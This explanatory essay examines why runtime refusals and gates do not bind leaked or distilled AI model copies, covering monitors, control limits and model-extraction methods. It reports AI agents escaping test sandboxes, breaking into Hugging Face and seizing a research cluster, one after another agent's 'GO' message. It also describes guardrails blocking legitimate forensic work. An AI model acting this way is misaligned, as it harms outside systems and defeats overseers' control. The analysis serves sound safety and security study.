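# Why runtime refusals do not bind a copied or leaked AI model

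## Weights, runtimes and the ways a model leaves its boundary

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep their best AI models on servers they own or rent, and sell access over the internet. Engineers call these hosted models. Ordinary software between the customer and the model can reject a request or block an action the model proposes.

The software around a model has an effect only while the model runs behind it. A model is data, so people can copy it. A thief may take the files, or a competitor may train a second model to imitate the first. Whoever runs the copy chooses the software around it and may use none. The copy will keep some of the original refusals and lose others, depending on which component produced them.

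### The file and the software around it

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that might come next; a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The weights are the numbers in that computation. A large model has many billions of them, and training consists of adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs come closer to what the developer is after. Afterwards they sit in files like any other data. (A set saved partway through training is a checkpoint, and a developer may have a lot of those.)

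A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who has the file, code that carries out the computation and enough suitable chips can run the model just as the developer can.

Developers also train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests. The resulting tendency, called a trained refusal, is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. A copy of the weights therefore includes the trained refusal, although it may not survive a new owner's attempts to remove it.

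A runtime refusal comes from the runtime, the software that an operator runs around the weights. The runtime includes accounts, usage limits, filters for incoming and outgoing text, tool permissions and logs. It also includes the harness, the program that passes text to the model, has its tool calls carried out and returns the results. Those tool calls can be carried out on a different machine from the one that holds the weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes the company uses for some training and testing, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute the model's actions.

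The system prompt, which is text the operator places ahead of the user's own to tell the model how to behave, blocks nothing, but it still matters because it influences what the model tries to do. After its models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model given the same kind of test would attack computers outside its task. With the harness and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than one percent of what it was with the plainer prompts the company uses for research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it had good reason to want this result. But if the figure is roughly right, a person who runs the weights without the production setup removes a set of filters and also gets a model that proposes different actions.

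### One request through a hosted agent

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps. The model itself can only produce text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in a format that the harness can read. The tool runs only when a program acts on that text.

Suppose that a user asks an agent what the weather is like in Tokyo today, and that the application has offered the model a weather tool. The example comes from LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail*, the manual page for a permission check in LiteLLM, a program that companies run between their applications and the models of various providers. It is a useful example because the question is harmless, and the request can fail all the same. In a typical hosted service it would travel like this:

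1. The request arrives with a key that identifies the customer, and the account system looks it up. A wrong key, a suspended account or a used-up allowance produces a "no" here. The model never receives the question.

2. An input filter reads the text. This is often a classifier, a smaller model that developers train to recognise unwanted requests. The weather question passes. A request to break into a server might not: for its standard customer service, OpenAI runs systems that block potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach the main model. That "no" comes from the filter, and the main model's weights play no part in it.

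3. The harness puts together the system prompt, the question and a list of the available tools, and runs the model on the result. The model may answer with a refusal in words. This is the trained refusal, the one "no" on the route that comes out of the weights.

4. More likely, the model writes a tool call that names the weather tool and gives Tokyo as the place. So far this is only a proposal. If the model has garbled the format or named a tool that does not exist, the harness returns an error, which is a "no" of a trivial kind.

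5. The permission check compares the proposed call with the operator's rules. In LiteLLM's example no rule mentions the weather tool and the default is to deny, so the user gets an error message to that effect. The model had been ready to make the call. The "no" comes from a line in a settings file.

6. If the call passes, the harness carries it out, in a sandbox or by contacting an outside service. A sandbox without a network connection cannot reach the weather service at all. The weather service may also reject the call, say because the operator has not paid. That last "no" is a resource-side control: it belongs to the owner of the thing that the call would act on, and neither the model nor its developer has any say in it.

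7. The runtime logs the request, the call and the result, and passes the result back to the model, which writes its answer. A log cannot refuse something that has already happened. A person or a program that reads the log can, however, stop the agent's next step or close the account.

Operators can build the fifth step in different ways. LiteLLM checks tool calls against a list. Its sample settings allow a command shell and any GitHub tool whose name fits a pattern, but deny a tool called "Read" and anything not on the list. Because the check matches only names, denying "Read" does not stop the command shell from reading files. OpenAI's Codex has an optional "auto-review" mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. Auto-review then either blocks the call or asks the user to confirm it, so the final refusal may come from the user.

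A user often cannot tell which component refused a request. LiteLLM offers two settings for a forbidden call. Under "block", the user gets the error message. Under "rewrite", the assistant's sample reply to the Tokyo question is "I can't fetch live weather", followed by the explanation that it has no real-time internet access. This reads like a model describing its own limits. The limit is real in a sense, but an operator imposed it with a rule and could lift it by editing one line. Anyone who judges a model's caution by its behaviour inside a product is therefore partly judging the product's settings.

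On this route, only the refusal in the third step is in the weights file. The developer or operator adds the others, except the weather service's, on the machines where the model runs.

### The boundary, and four things that can cross it

A developer therefore has a reason to care where its model runs and who can reach it. The boundary is the set of machines and people within which the developer intends to keep the model and apply controls to it. An employee, a contractor or a customer with a valid key is inside the boundary for some purposes, wherever that person is. The boundary may also include machines owned by someone else, such as a cloud provider under contract to the developer.

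Four different things can get past this boundary, and they leave the developer in very different positions. News reports tend to call any of them a "leak" or an "escape".

| What crosses | What is then outside | Who runs the model | Can the developer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hosted model | Answers from the original model, in the wrong hands | The developer | Yes, by closing the access |
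| The model's actions | Effects on other people's systems | The developer | Yes, though the effects remain |
| The weights | The original model, as a file | Whoever has the file | No |
| The abilities, as learned by another model | A different model with some of the same skills | Whoever trained it | No |

Only the last two rows describe escaped copies, meaning models that run outside the boundary without the developer's runtime. The third row is a leaked copy, and the fourth is a reproduced copy, which someone makes by training another model on the original's outputs. American officials and companies have accused Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale.

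A developer that can switch a model off can also take milder steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and then restored access for a limited group. Each of those steps depended on the model running on OpenAI's own systems. A developer that learns of a similar fault in a copy on someone else's computer can do little more than warn people.

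One crossing can lead to another. A person with unauthorised access can save the answers and use them for training, which moves the case from the first row to the fourth. An agent whose actions reach the computer where the weights are stored could in principle copy them, which would move the case from the second row to the third. Each case should therefore be checked for which crossings occurred. Two incidents of 2026 are good tests because the press described one as a leak and the other as an escape.

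### Unauthorised access to Mythos, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to selected organisations. A few members of a private online forum reportedly gained unauthorised access the same day and kept using the model regularly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) gave the first account on 21 April, based on one unnamed person and documentation that the reporters had seen.

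*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's explanation of how the group gained access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with a correct guess about where the model was, based partly on information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* describes this as an online location.

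The group gained access to a hosted model, sending it requests and receiving answers. Fortune's headline used the word "leaked", but the article describes people using a program, and none of the coverage mentions a copy of the weights. The failure occurred at the first step of the route that the Tokyo request took, where the account system let in people Anthropic had not approved. Any filters and logs Anthropic had set up for that contractor's requests presumably applied to the group's requests too, although no report covers this.

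Anthropic could still switch the model off for these users by withdrawing the contractor's access or, at worst, by taking Mythos offline for everyone. The group reportedly still had access when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to TechRadar, that it had no evidence of access beyond an outside vendor's systems. A company can truthfully say that before it has investigated very far. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut the group off.

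The case also shows that a model's boundary can include thousands of people who can query it, even if the developer guards the weights file very closely. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who estimated that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 or so companies in the programme. Lindner also said that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easy this first entry had been. His estimate of how many people had access does not depend on that claim.

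### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, which matters because many other organisations download weights from there.

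Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the research model did most of the damage. Both were taking a test of hacking skill in sandboxes without direct access to the internet. OpenAI counted 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. Agents that were stuck began to look for the answers elsewhere. Without any human telling them to, they found flaws in supporting software that the sandboxes could reach, got onto the internet through it, and then broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions.

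OpenAI deliberately left out most of the refusals in the seven steps because it wanted to measure the full extent of the models' skill. It ran the test without its customer filters, production system prompts or review of tool calls, and nothing monitored the models' written reasoning. The main safeguard left in the runtime was the sandbox with its restricted network, and the agents got around it. OpenAI later ran the missing safeguards over records of the incident and found that they would have flagged much of the dangerous activity. It also estimated that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made these estimates in hindsight, when it knew what to look for, but they suggest that the safeguards failed mainly because it had left them off.

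Some agents, but not all, refused because of training in their weights, without any filter to back it up. OpenAI published excerpts in which an agent came across the others' plans, wrote that they were clearly unethical and took no part. In another case, an agent noted that the attack was outside its task and paused, but went ahead after a second agent posted a "GO" message.

The models kept running on OpenAI's machines while their commands took effect on Hugging Face's, so only their actions crossed the boundary. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the models as having been loose on the internet for several days. That fairly describes what they could reach, but a reader could easily take it to mean that copies of the models were at large, which no published account supports.

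The agents' access to OpenAI's internal systems raises the question of whether they took any weights. From 13 July they turned from Hugging Face back to those systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached a store of cloud credentials. The OpenAI technical report on the incident lists what the agents took, including source code, credentials and private data from Hugging Face, but the list contains no weights. OpenAI describes the cluster as one that supported its virtual machines, where actions run, and does not describe it as a store of models. However, the report does not explicitly state that investigators checked for stolen weights and found none.

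The evidence best supports the conclusion that no weights left OpenAI, but this rests largely on OpenAI's word. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. The takeover of the cluster came six days after that period ended. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged as an adviser, helped validate the main findings.

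OpenAI was able to switch off the models. An alert came in shortly after noon, Universal Time, on 19 July, and staff began to stop the test runs about five and a half hours later. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work with this family of research models and locked down the weights. Two days later it ended all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It moved the stored checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using and began to encrypt the files under new keys. Encrypting the files protects the copies a company still has, but it would not protect a copy that had already left in readable form.

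This kind of control has limits. Even on its own premises, a developer may need time to find every copy of a file. On 29 July, almost a week after the shutdown, OpenAI found another checkpoint of the same family still in use and shut that down as well. OpenAI could also have acted sooner, but did not know that it needed to. The agents had reached the internet by 8 July, eleven days before the alert that led to the shutdown. In late June, after an earlier alert about the same test, the staff on call had advised that there was no need to stop it.

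Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after an error in the setup of an outside company's test environment left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, to which the testers had deliberately connected it. All of these tests were deliberately run without the models' cyber safeguards. Because Anthropic reports actions that reached outside systems in each case, they belong in the second row of the table with the Hugging Face case.

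### Publishing the weights on purpose

Many developers deliberately let their weights cross the boundary by publishing them for anyone to download. Hugging Face used one of these open-weight models that July to analyse the records of the break-in. Its staff first tried hosted models from commercial providers. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

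Technically, Hugging Face was then in the same position as someone with a leaked file, because it had the weights and supplied the runtime. Z.ai was not checking an account, filtering requests or keeping a log, and it could not have switched the model off. Any remaining safeguards came from GLM 5.2's weights or from controls Hugging Face had chosen to add.

Publication differs from a leak because the developer has given permission. The boundary depends on what the developer intends, so publishing the weights extends it to everyone who downloads them, and their copies have not escaped. A developer that plans to publish can also test the model beforehand on the assumption that it will run without filters, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen may have been relying on them. However, a leak may give the weights to only one group, while publication makes them available to anyone.

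People disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile. In July 2026, more than 50 companies signed an open letter arguing that open-weight models widen access to AI and keep providers in competition. In its newsletter on the letter, the Center for AI Safety pointed to the loss of control, because the developer of a closed model can repair a weakness in its safeguards once somebody finds it, while the developer of an open model has very little influence over what users do. Neither side disputes that a repair to a hosted service reaches every user at once, whereas a downloaded file stays as it is until its owner replaces it.

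When Hugging Face first described the break-in, it did not know what kind of model had attacked it and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without safeguards. The attackers were in fact two models running on OpenAI's own machines, with most of their safeguards switched off for a test. Hugging Face could see only the models' actions, which can look much the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion on its own side, and once OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, it could stop the runs and restrict access to the weights. No developer could have done that if the agents had been running from a downloaded file.

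## Why a refusal binds only the calls that pass through it

The reason that a developer's filters do not follow a downloaded model is general, and four premises set it out:

1. A runtime refusal is an act of a program that stands between a call the model proposes and the execution of that call.
2. The program affects only the calls that someone routes through it.
3. Whoever runs a copy elsewhere chooses the program that stands around it.
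4. The copy has enough of the original's ability without the original program.

Therefore the original runtime's refusals do not limit the copy.

"Call" here includes plain answers as well as tool calls, because an output filter can intercept an answer before it reaches the user, just as a runtime check can intercept a tool call.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that the refusals do not apply to the copy. Premise 4 is needed because a copy that could do nothing harmful would not need refusals. It is also the premise that depends most on experiments, and whether it holds may depend on whether the copy was leaked or reproduced.

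The conclusion applies only to refusals from the original runtime, not to those from the weights, a new host or a resource owner.

### A program between the proposal and the act

Some developers build premise 1 into their designs explicitly. Jin's *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that separates the actions a model proposes from those the host authorises and executes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls, such as requiring an identity check before some other action. In one example, the model skips the identity check and writes the call for the later action. With Agent-C in place, the model still writes that call, but Agent-C finds that it breaks the rule.

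A runtime refusal can improve the system that contains it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on a tool's inputs and on the state of a database made an agent safer and helped it complete more of its tasks. The checks blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the database and left the agent unable to finish the job.

### Reference monitors and complete mediation

Premise 2 has been familiar in computer security for half a century. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it paid for a study of how to do this safely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a mechanism called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor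 must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's example of a failure was the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time, with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check did not cover work that the operating system did for the user. The operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was also far too large to test completely, and teams hired to break in had succeeded several times.

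*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states this requirement as a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal use. The paper describes a designer who builds an impenetrable wall around each object, puts a door in the wall and posts a guard at the door. The guard checks only the people who come to the door, so the protection depends on the wall leaving no other way in.

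Anderson stated explicitly that the reference monitor assumes physical protection of the computer and the media on which the files are stored. A thief who took the tapes and read them on another machine would bypass the monitor, as would a thief who copied a weights file and ran it elsewhere.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer could run a borrowed program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that confinement is "not an intrinsic property of a program". Somebody imposes it while the program runs, so the same program can be confined on one computer and free on another. For an AI model, this amounts to premises 2 and 3 together.

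Early monitors such as Anderson's were placed with the resources they protected. A user could make ten copies of a program, and each copy still had to go through the monitor to reach a file, because the file had not moved. Much of a hosted model's runtime is instead placed with the model, which makes the requests. A copy of the model running elsewhere can make requests without going through that runtime.

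### The gate and the model

Let *M* be the model and *c* its context, which consists of the system prompt, the user's request, earlier results and any random numbers used to pick tokens. The model proposes the call *M*(*c*). Let *F* be the set of forbidden calls, and let *G* be the gate, which passes on any call outside *F* and replaces any call in *F* with a refusal. The hosted system is the gate applied to the model's proposed call, *G*(*M*(*c*)).

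The developer can now guarantee that, for every *c*, *G*(*M*(*c*)) is not in *F*. This follows from the definition of *G* alone, so it holds whether *M* never proposes a forbidden call or proposes only forbidden calls. It is therefore impossible to tell from the guarantee alone which kind of model is behind the gate.

A copy elsewhere runs as *G′*(*M*(*c*)), where *G′* is whatever the new host has installed. If *G′* passes everything, the result is *M*(*c*), and the two models in the example behave in opposite ways. Because the guarantee holds whatever the model proposes, the host doesn't have to trust the model, but the host also can't learn anything about *M* alone from it. To learn about *M*, someone has to examine its proposals, either with the gate removed or with a record of what reached it.

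Real agents work in many steps, and a gate may change its rules along the way, but the result is the same. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) treats the agent and its monitor as a pair, each with its own state. At each step the agent may make a request, the monitor allows or denies it, and the agent learns the decision. The paper is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

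In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number and then reads the email, which contains a hidden instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. In one version, the monitor allows the fetch, and the attacker sees the number. In the other, the monitor withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email, so when the model attempts the same call, the monitor denies it. Dongol concludes that the first version is insecure and the second secure, and a proof checker has verified both results. "Secure" here means that the attacker learns nothing beyond what an agent that ignored the hidden instructions would also have revealed. The two versions have the same task and model and differ in one monitor setting, so the model alone does not determine whether the system is secure.

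Dongol also proves a general theorem: the agent is secure in this sense, for a very wide range of model behaviour, if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted material. Each injection must be a single call, and the timing of the model's obedience must not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. The theorem also assumes that the model reaches tools and untrusted material only through the monitor. Dongol notes that this assumption fails if the agent has a browser that the monitor does not control. The theorem therefore does not apply to a copy whose new host has installed no monitor.

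Builders of such gates often state the limits of their guarantees. *Agenra* (2026) describes a small core program, with mathematically proved properties, that checks each call before the tool runs. The core can also check that a human reviewer's approval exists and that the agent has not already used it, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly. The proofs do not cover the ordinary Python code that carries calls to the core, so that code has to be trusted. Because the guarantee depends on this code even in the developer's own system, it cannot extend to a system where nothing delivers calls to the core.

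### The same weights in two places

Suppose a company runs a model at site A, where the runtime refuses every forbidden call. In one day the model works on 10,000 tasks and proposes 400 forbidden calls. The runtime refuses all 400, so the logged refusal rate is 100%.

Someone else runs a copy of the same weights at site B, with a program that executes whatever the model proposes. On the same day, the copy works on 1,000 tasks and proposes forbidden calls at the same rate as at site A, and the program executes all 40 of them. Across both sites, the refusal rate is 400 out of 440, or about 91%. The next day, site B handles 100,000 tasks and executes 4,000 forbidden calls, while site A has another day like the first. The combined refusal rate falls to about 9%, although the log at site A is accurate and still shows 100%.

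The log records what the gate did with the calls that reached it. If it also records the model's proposals, it shows how often the model proposed something forbidden, which was four times per hundred tasks. That rate is more useful to anyone worried about site B because it describes the model's behaviour rather than the gate's, but it is still a rough guide. OpenAI's experiments after the July break-in suggested that the harness and system prompt can change such a rate by a factor of a hundred or more, and the people at site B may have taken the copy because they want it to do forbidden things.

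It is also easy for a company to mistake a fall in forbidden proposals for a sign that its model has become safer. If the users who ask for forbidden things move from site A to site B, the refusals logged at site A may fall from 400 a day to 50 with no change in the model.

Unlike the log in the thought experiment, a real log can also miss violations, because a gate can refuse only what it recognises as forbidden. For example, the log for LiteLLM's rule against the "Read" tool would show a perfect record even if the agent read the same files through the command shell.

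People outside site A cannot tell from the system's behavior which actions the gate has blocked. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can hold back an agent's actions before they take effect, and notes that an abandoned action looks from outside as if the agent had never proposed it. A reckless model behind a good gate can therefore look the same as a cautious model to anyone without access to the log. Site B may have no log, or only one that the copy's owner keeps.

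The refusal log at site A would not necessarily reveal that a copy exists, either. Lampson pointed out that a customer who receives wrong results has evidence of the fault, whereas a leak of confidential data generally leaves no sign. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a break-in could replace a strong defence, like an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, which a thief can get into but not without visible damage. They added that designers of computer systems rarely used this approach, because copying usually damages nothing and a clever attacker can erase the traces. A company may well detect a theft of weights by monitoring its network traffic, but a perfect score in the refusal log is no substitute for a record of that traffic.

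### Three places where a control can sit

A developer can put a control in the model's weights or in the runtime. The owner of a resource that a call would act on, such as a bank account or a laboratory's order desk, can put a control on that resource. Escape affects these three kinds of control differently.

| Where the control sits | Examples | After the weights leak | After another model reproduces the abilities |
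|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Trained refusals; dangerous knowledge left out of training | It goes with the file, and the new owner can try to remove it | It is present only if the new model's own training produced it |
| In the host's runtime | Filters, permission checks, accounts, logs | It stays behind, and the new host chooses what replaces it | It stays behind, though it may have limited which outputs the copier could collect |
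| At the resource | A bank's own authorisation | It still applies when the copy tries to use that resource | It still applies, whichever model makes the call |

Controls in the weights can take forms other than refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studies filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal even if someone removes its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who hold a model's weights can undo its safety training, retrain it for harmful uses or delete protective code. The report is discussing open-weight models, but someone with a stolen or leaked copy has the same options.

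Runtime filters cannot stop someone who has the weights from altering them. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) makes this point about the models that developers use to screen inputs and outputs, though these remain useful in a deployed service.

In the last column, the result depends on what the new model learned. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that adversarial distillation can reproduce a model's core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". The Forum is an industry body whose members have a commercial interest in preventing imitation, but the warning is carefully worded, since "necessarily" allows that some refusals may carry over.

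The original runtime can also influence a reproduced copy before the copy exists. If it refuses to release a certain kind of answer, the copier cannot train on such answers. This qualifies the argument slightly, but it only limits the training material. The runtime cannot control what the copy does once training is over.

A resource-side control still works after both kinds of escape because the resource has not moved. Like Anderson's monitor, the control sits next to the thing it protects. But it covers only actions that need the resource. If the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon, a copy can produce it without anyone's permission.

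### An objection to each premise

Premise 1 holds even though a runtime can influence the model as well as refuse its calls. A system prompt changes what the model proposes, and Agent-C can apply its rules while the model is still writing a call. A refusal can also affect what the agent tries next. *Kairos*, for example, has to tell the agent when an action is refused, so that the agent does not continue as if the action had taken place. The runtime supplies these influences while the model is running, and they leave the weights file unchanged. A developer could make the influence permanent by training the model on the refused calls, but the result would be a trained refusal.

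Even a gate with no way around it covers only the calls within its own installation, so a well-designed system is not a counterexample to premise 2. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes such a system, called ARM, which runs as a separate process that the agent cannot modify. Every tool call passes through ARM on the way to the tool server, and the design allows no alternative path. But a copy of the model on another computer is a separate installation without ARM, and better engineering at the original site would not change that. Refusals can have indirect effects elsewhere, for instance if staff notice a refused attack and warn the intended victim, but the victim's own defences then have to stop the copy.

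Premise 3 would be false if a developer could tie the weights to an approved runtime. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of restriction "putting strings on information", and gave the example of a client who wants to stop a tax adviser from passing income figures to a mailing-list company. They reported in 1975 that computer systems with such strings were rare and that the mechanisms were incomplete. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses a modern version, in which encryption would let only someone with the right key modify a model's weights. It calls such methods promising but early-stage and technically demanding.

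A person who has readable weights and full control of a suitable computer can choose what software to run around them. A developer could try to prevent this by encrypting the weights or making them run only on approved chips. Whether these measures would stop a thief is an empirical question about how well the keys and hardware resist attack. Neither measure would affect a reproduced copy, because the copier trained its weights from scratch or started from another model's.

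Premise 4 is open to doubt because much of a product's ability may come from things other than the model's weights. A hosted agent has a well-tuned harness, good tools and many chips, and a copy may have none of them. A leaked copy has the original weights intact, but experiments are needed to show how much the missing harness and chips matter. For a reproduced copy, almost everything has to be tested, because a student model may learn one of its teacher's skills well and another hardly at all. What counts as "enough" also depends on the task. A copy that fails at advanced mathematics may still be good enough to write convincing fraudulent emails.

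### Guarding the information that a copier needs

Even if the runtime cannot control a copied model, a developer might use the runtime to make copying harder. Das (2026) proposes a gate for this purpose in *Beyond Attestation*, an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working papers submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. This draft is one person's proposal and is not a standard. Das also filed a patent disclosure on it (IETF, 2026), and so may have a financial interest in its adoption.

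The draft is mainly about outputs that contain more information than an ordinary answer, such as the probabilities that a model gave to all the words it might have written. This extra information can make distillation more efficient. In the draft's example, a business partner is allowed 100 of these detailed responses. If the partner asks for another, the model may still compute it, but the gate does not release it. The gate keeps the count in protected storage, so restoring an old backup of the software does not reset it.

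Das applies complete mediation strictly. The design has failed if the same information could leave through a debugging tool or a direct link between chips without passing the gate. The draft also describes a subtler bypass, in which an attacker who controls the software that labels each response could mark a protected one as ordinary and so send it out by the unrestricted route. To prevent this, Das proposes that the protected part of the system do the labelling, or at least check it.

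Even a perfect gate of this kind would not restrict ordinary answers. Das concedes that anyone allowed to collect those answers can still use them for training, and that the known cases of distillation from leading models have mostly relied on them alone. Lampson described a similar problem in 1973. One way a borrowed program could leak data was through the bill for its use, which the program's owner had to receive. A fixed format could cut the information in a bill to a few bits, but a provider cannot do the same to an AI model's answers, because customers are paying for the content.

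## How a model is reproduced from its outputs

Das's gate does not affect ordinary answers, and a copier can do a good deal with them. How much depends on the copier's aim. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks the possible aims by how exact the copy has to be. The most ambitious is to recover the original's parameters, which for a language model are its weights. A less ambitious aim is fidelity, which means the copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. The easiest is task accuracy, which means the copy does some task about as well as the original, even if it works differently.

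Premise 4 of the argument, that the copy has enough of the original's ability, requires only task accuracy. Parameter recovery is still a good place to start, because it takes only three questions and school algebra for a very simple model, and the reasons it fails for a large model explain why copiers use distillation.

### Solving for the parameters

A logistic regression is a small model that turns a few numbers into a probability, for example the probability that a loan applicant will repay. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. With two inputs:

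score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that companies selling predictions over the internet returned this score to many decimal places, along with the plain yes or no. Anyone can undo the squeezing, because z = ln(score / (1 − score)). Each score then becomes a linear equation in the unknown parameters. Two inputs mean three unknowns, so three scores are enough:

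| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | z | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1.99 | w₁ ≈ 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | −0.99 | w₂ ≈ −1 |

The copier never queried the input (1, 1), but can now work out that z is about 1 there and that the original will return 0.73. The small errors in the weights come from rounding the scores to two decimals. With four decimals, the second score would be 0.8808 and the weight would be 2.000.

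A logistic regression with *d* inputs can be copied by solving equations built from *d* + 1 of its scores. Tramèr and colleagues tried this and related methods on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, attacking models they had trained there themselves in place of a victim's. Copying a model that recognised handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Their longest attack on the two services was on a decision tree, which has no such equations and needs a search instead. It took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. At the prices BigML's customers then paid, that many queries cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars.

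Returning only the yes or no makes a model harder to copy exactly, but does not prevent copying. In the example, weights of 2 and −1 give the same yes or no on every input as weights of 4 and −2, so a copier cannot tell from the answers which weights the model uses. But the copier can still search for the line where yes turns into no. Without the scores, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries, and still got copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

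### Why this does not work on a large language model

Inverting the logistic function turns a logistic regression's outputs into linear equations in its weights. A large language model passes its input through dozens of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output, and nobody knows how to rearrange the equations to isolate its billions of weights. Jagielski and colleagues recovered a neural network's weights directly, but the network had two layers and they had access to its outputs at very high precision.

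They also showed why a copier should not expect to recover the exact weights from outputs alone. In a common type of network, doubling all the weights leading into a unit and halving all the weights leading out of it does not change the network's outputs, and neither does reordering the units within a layer. A huge number of different weight files therefore behave identically, and a copier cannot tell from the outputs which one the developer has. The best a copier could hope for is a functionally equivalent model, meaning one that gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

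Even functional equivalence can be impractical to achieve for quite small networks. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks with a width of 3*k* units take on the order of *p*^*k* queries to copy this way, where *p* is the number of values that each input can take. If the inputs are image pixels with 256 possible values, a network 30 units wide (*k* = 10) takes about 10²⁴ queries. The networks in the proof return zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs, which the copier has to find. These networks are a deliberate worst case, and a normally trained network may be much easier to copy. But a language model could likewise behave oddly in response to one rare phrase, and a copier would have no way of knowing which phrase to try.

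Text also carries less information than precise scores. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most about 17 bits. A trillion weights of one byte each amount to 8 trillion bits. Someone copying the model would therefore need at least half a trillion tokens to determine arbitrary weights, even if every token gave entirely new information and there were a method for recovering weights from text. No such method exists, and real text is predictable enough that each token carries much less than 17 bits.

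### The same answers or the same skill

Fidelity and task accuracy measure only the copy's behaviour, not whether its weights match the original's. Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the original to a question drawn from a chosen set. Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the right answer.

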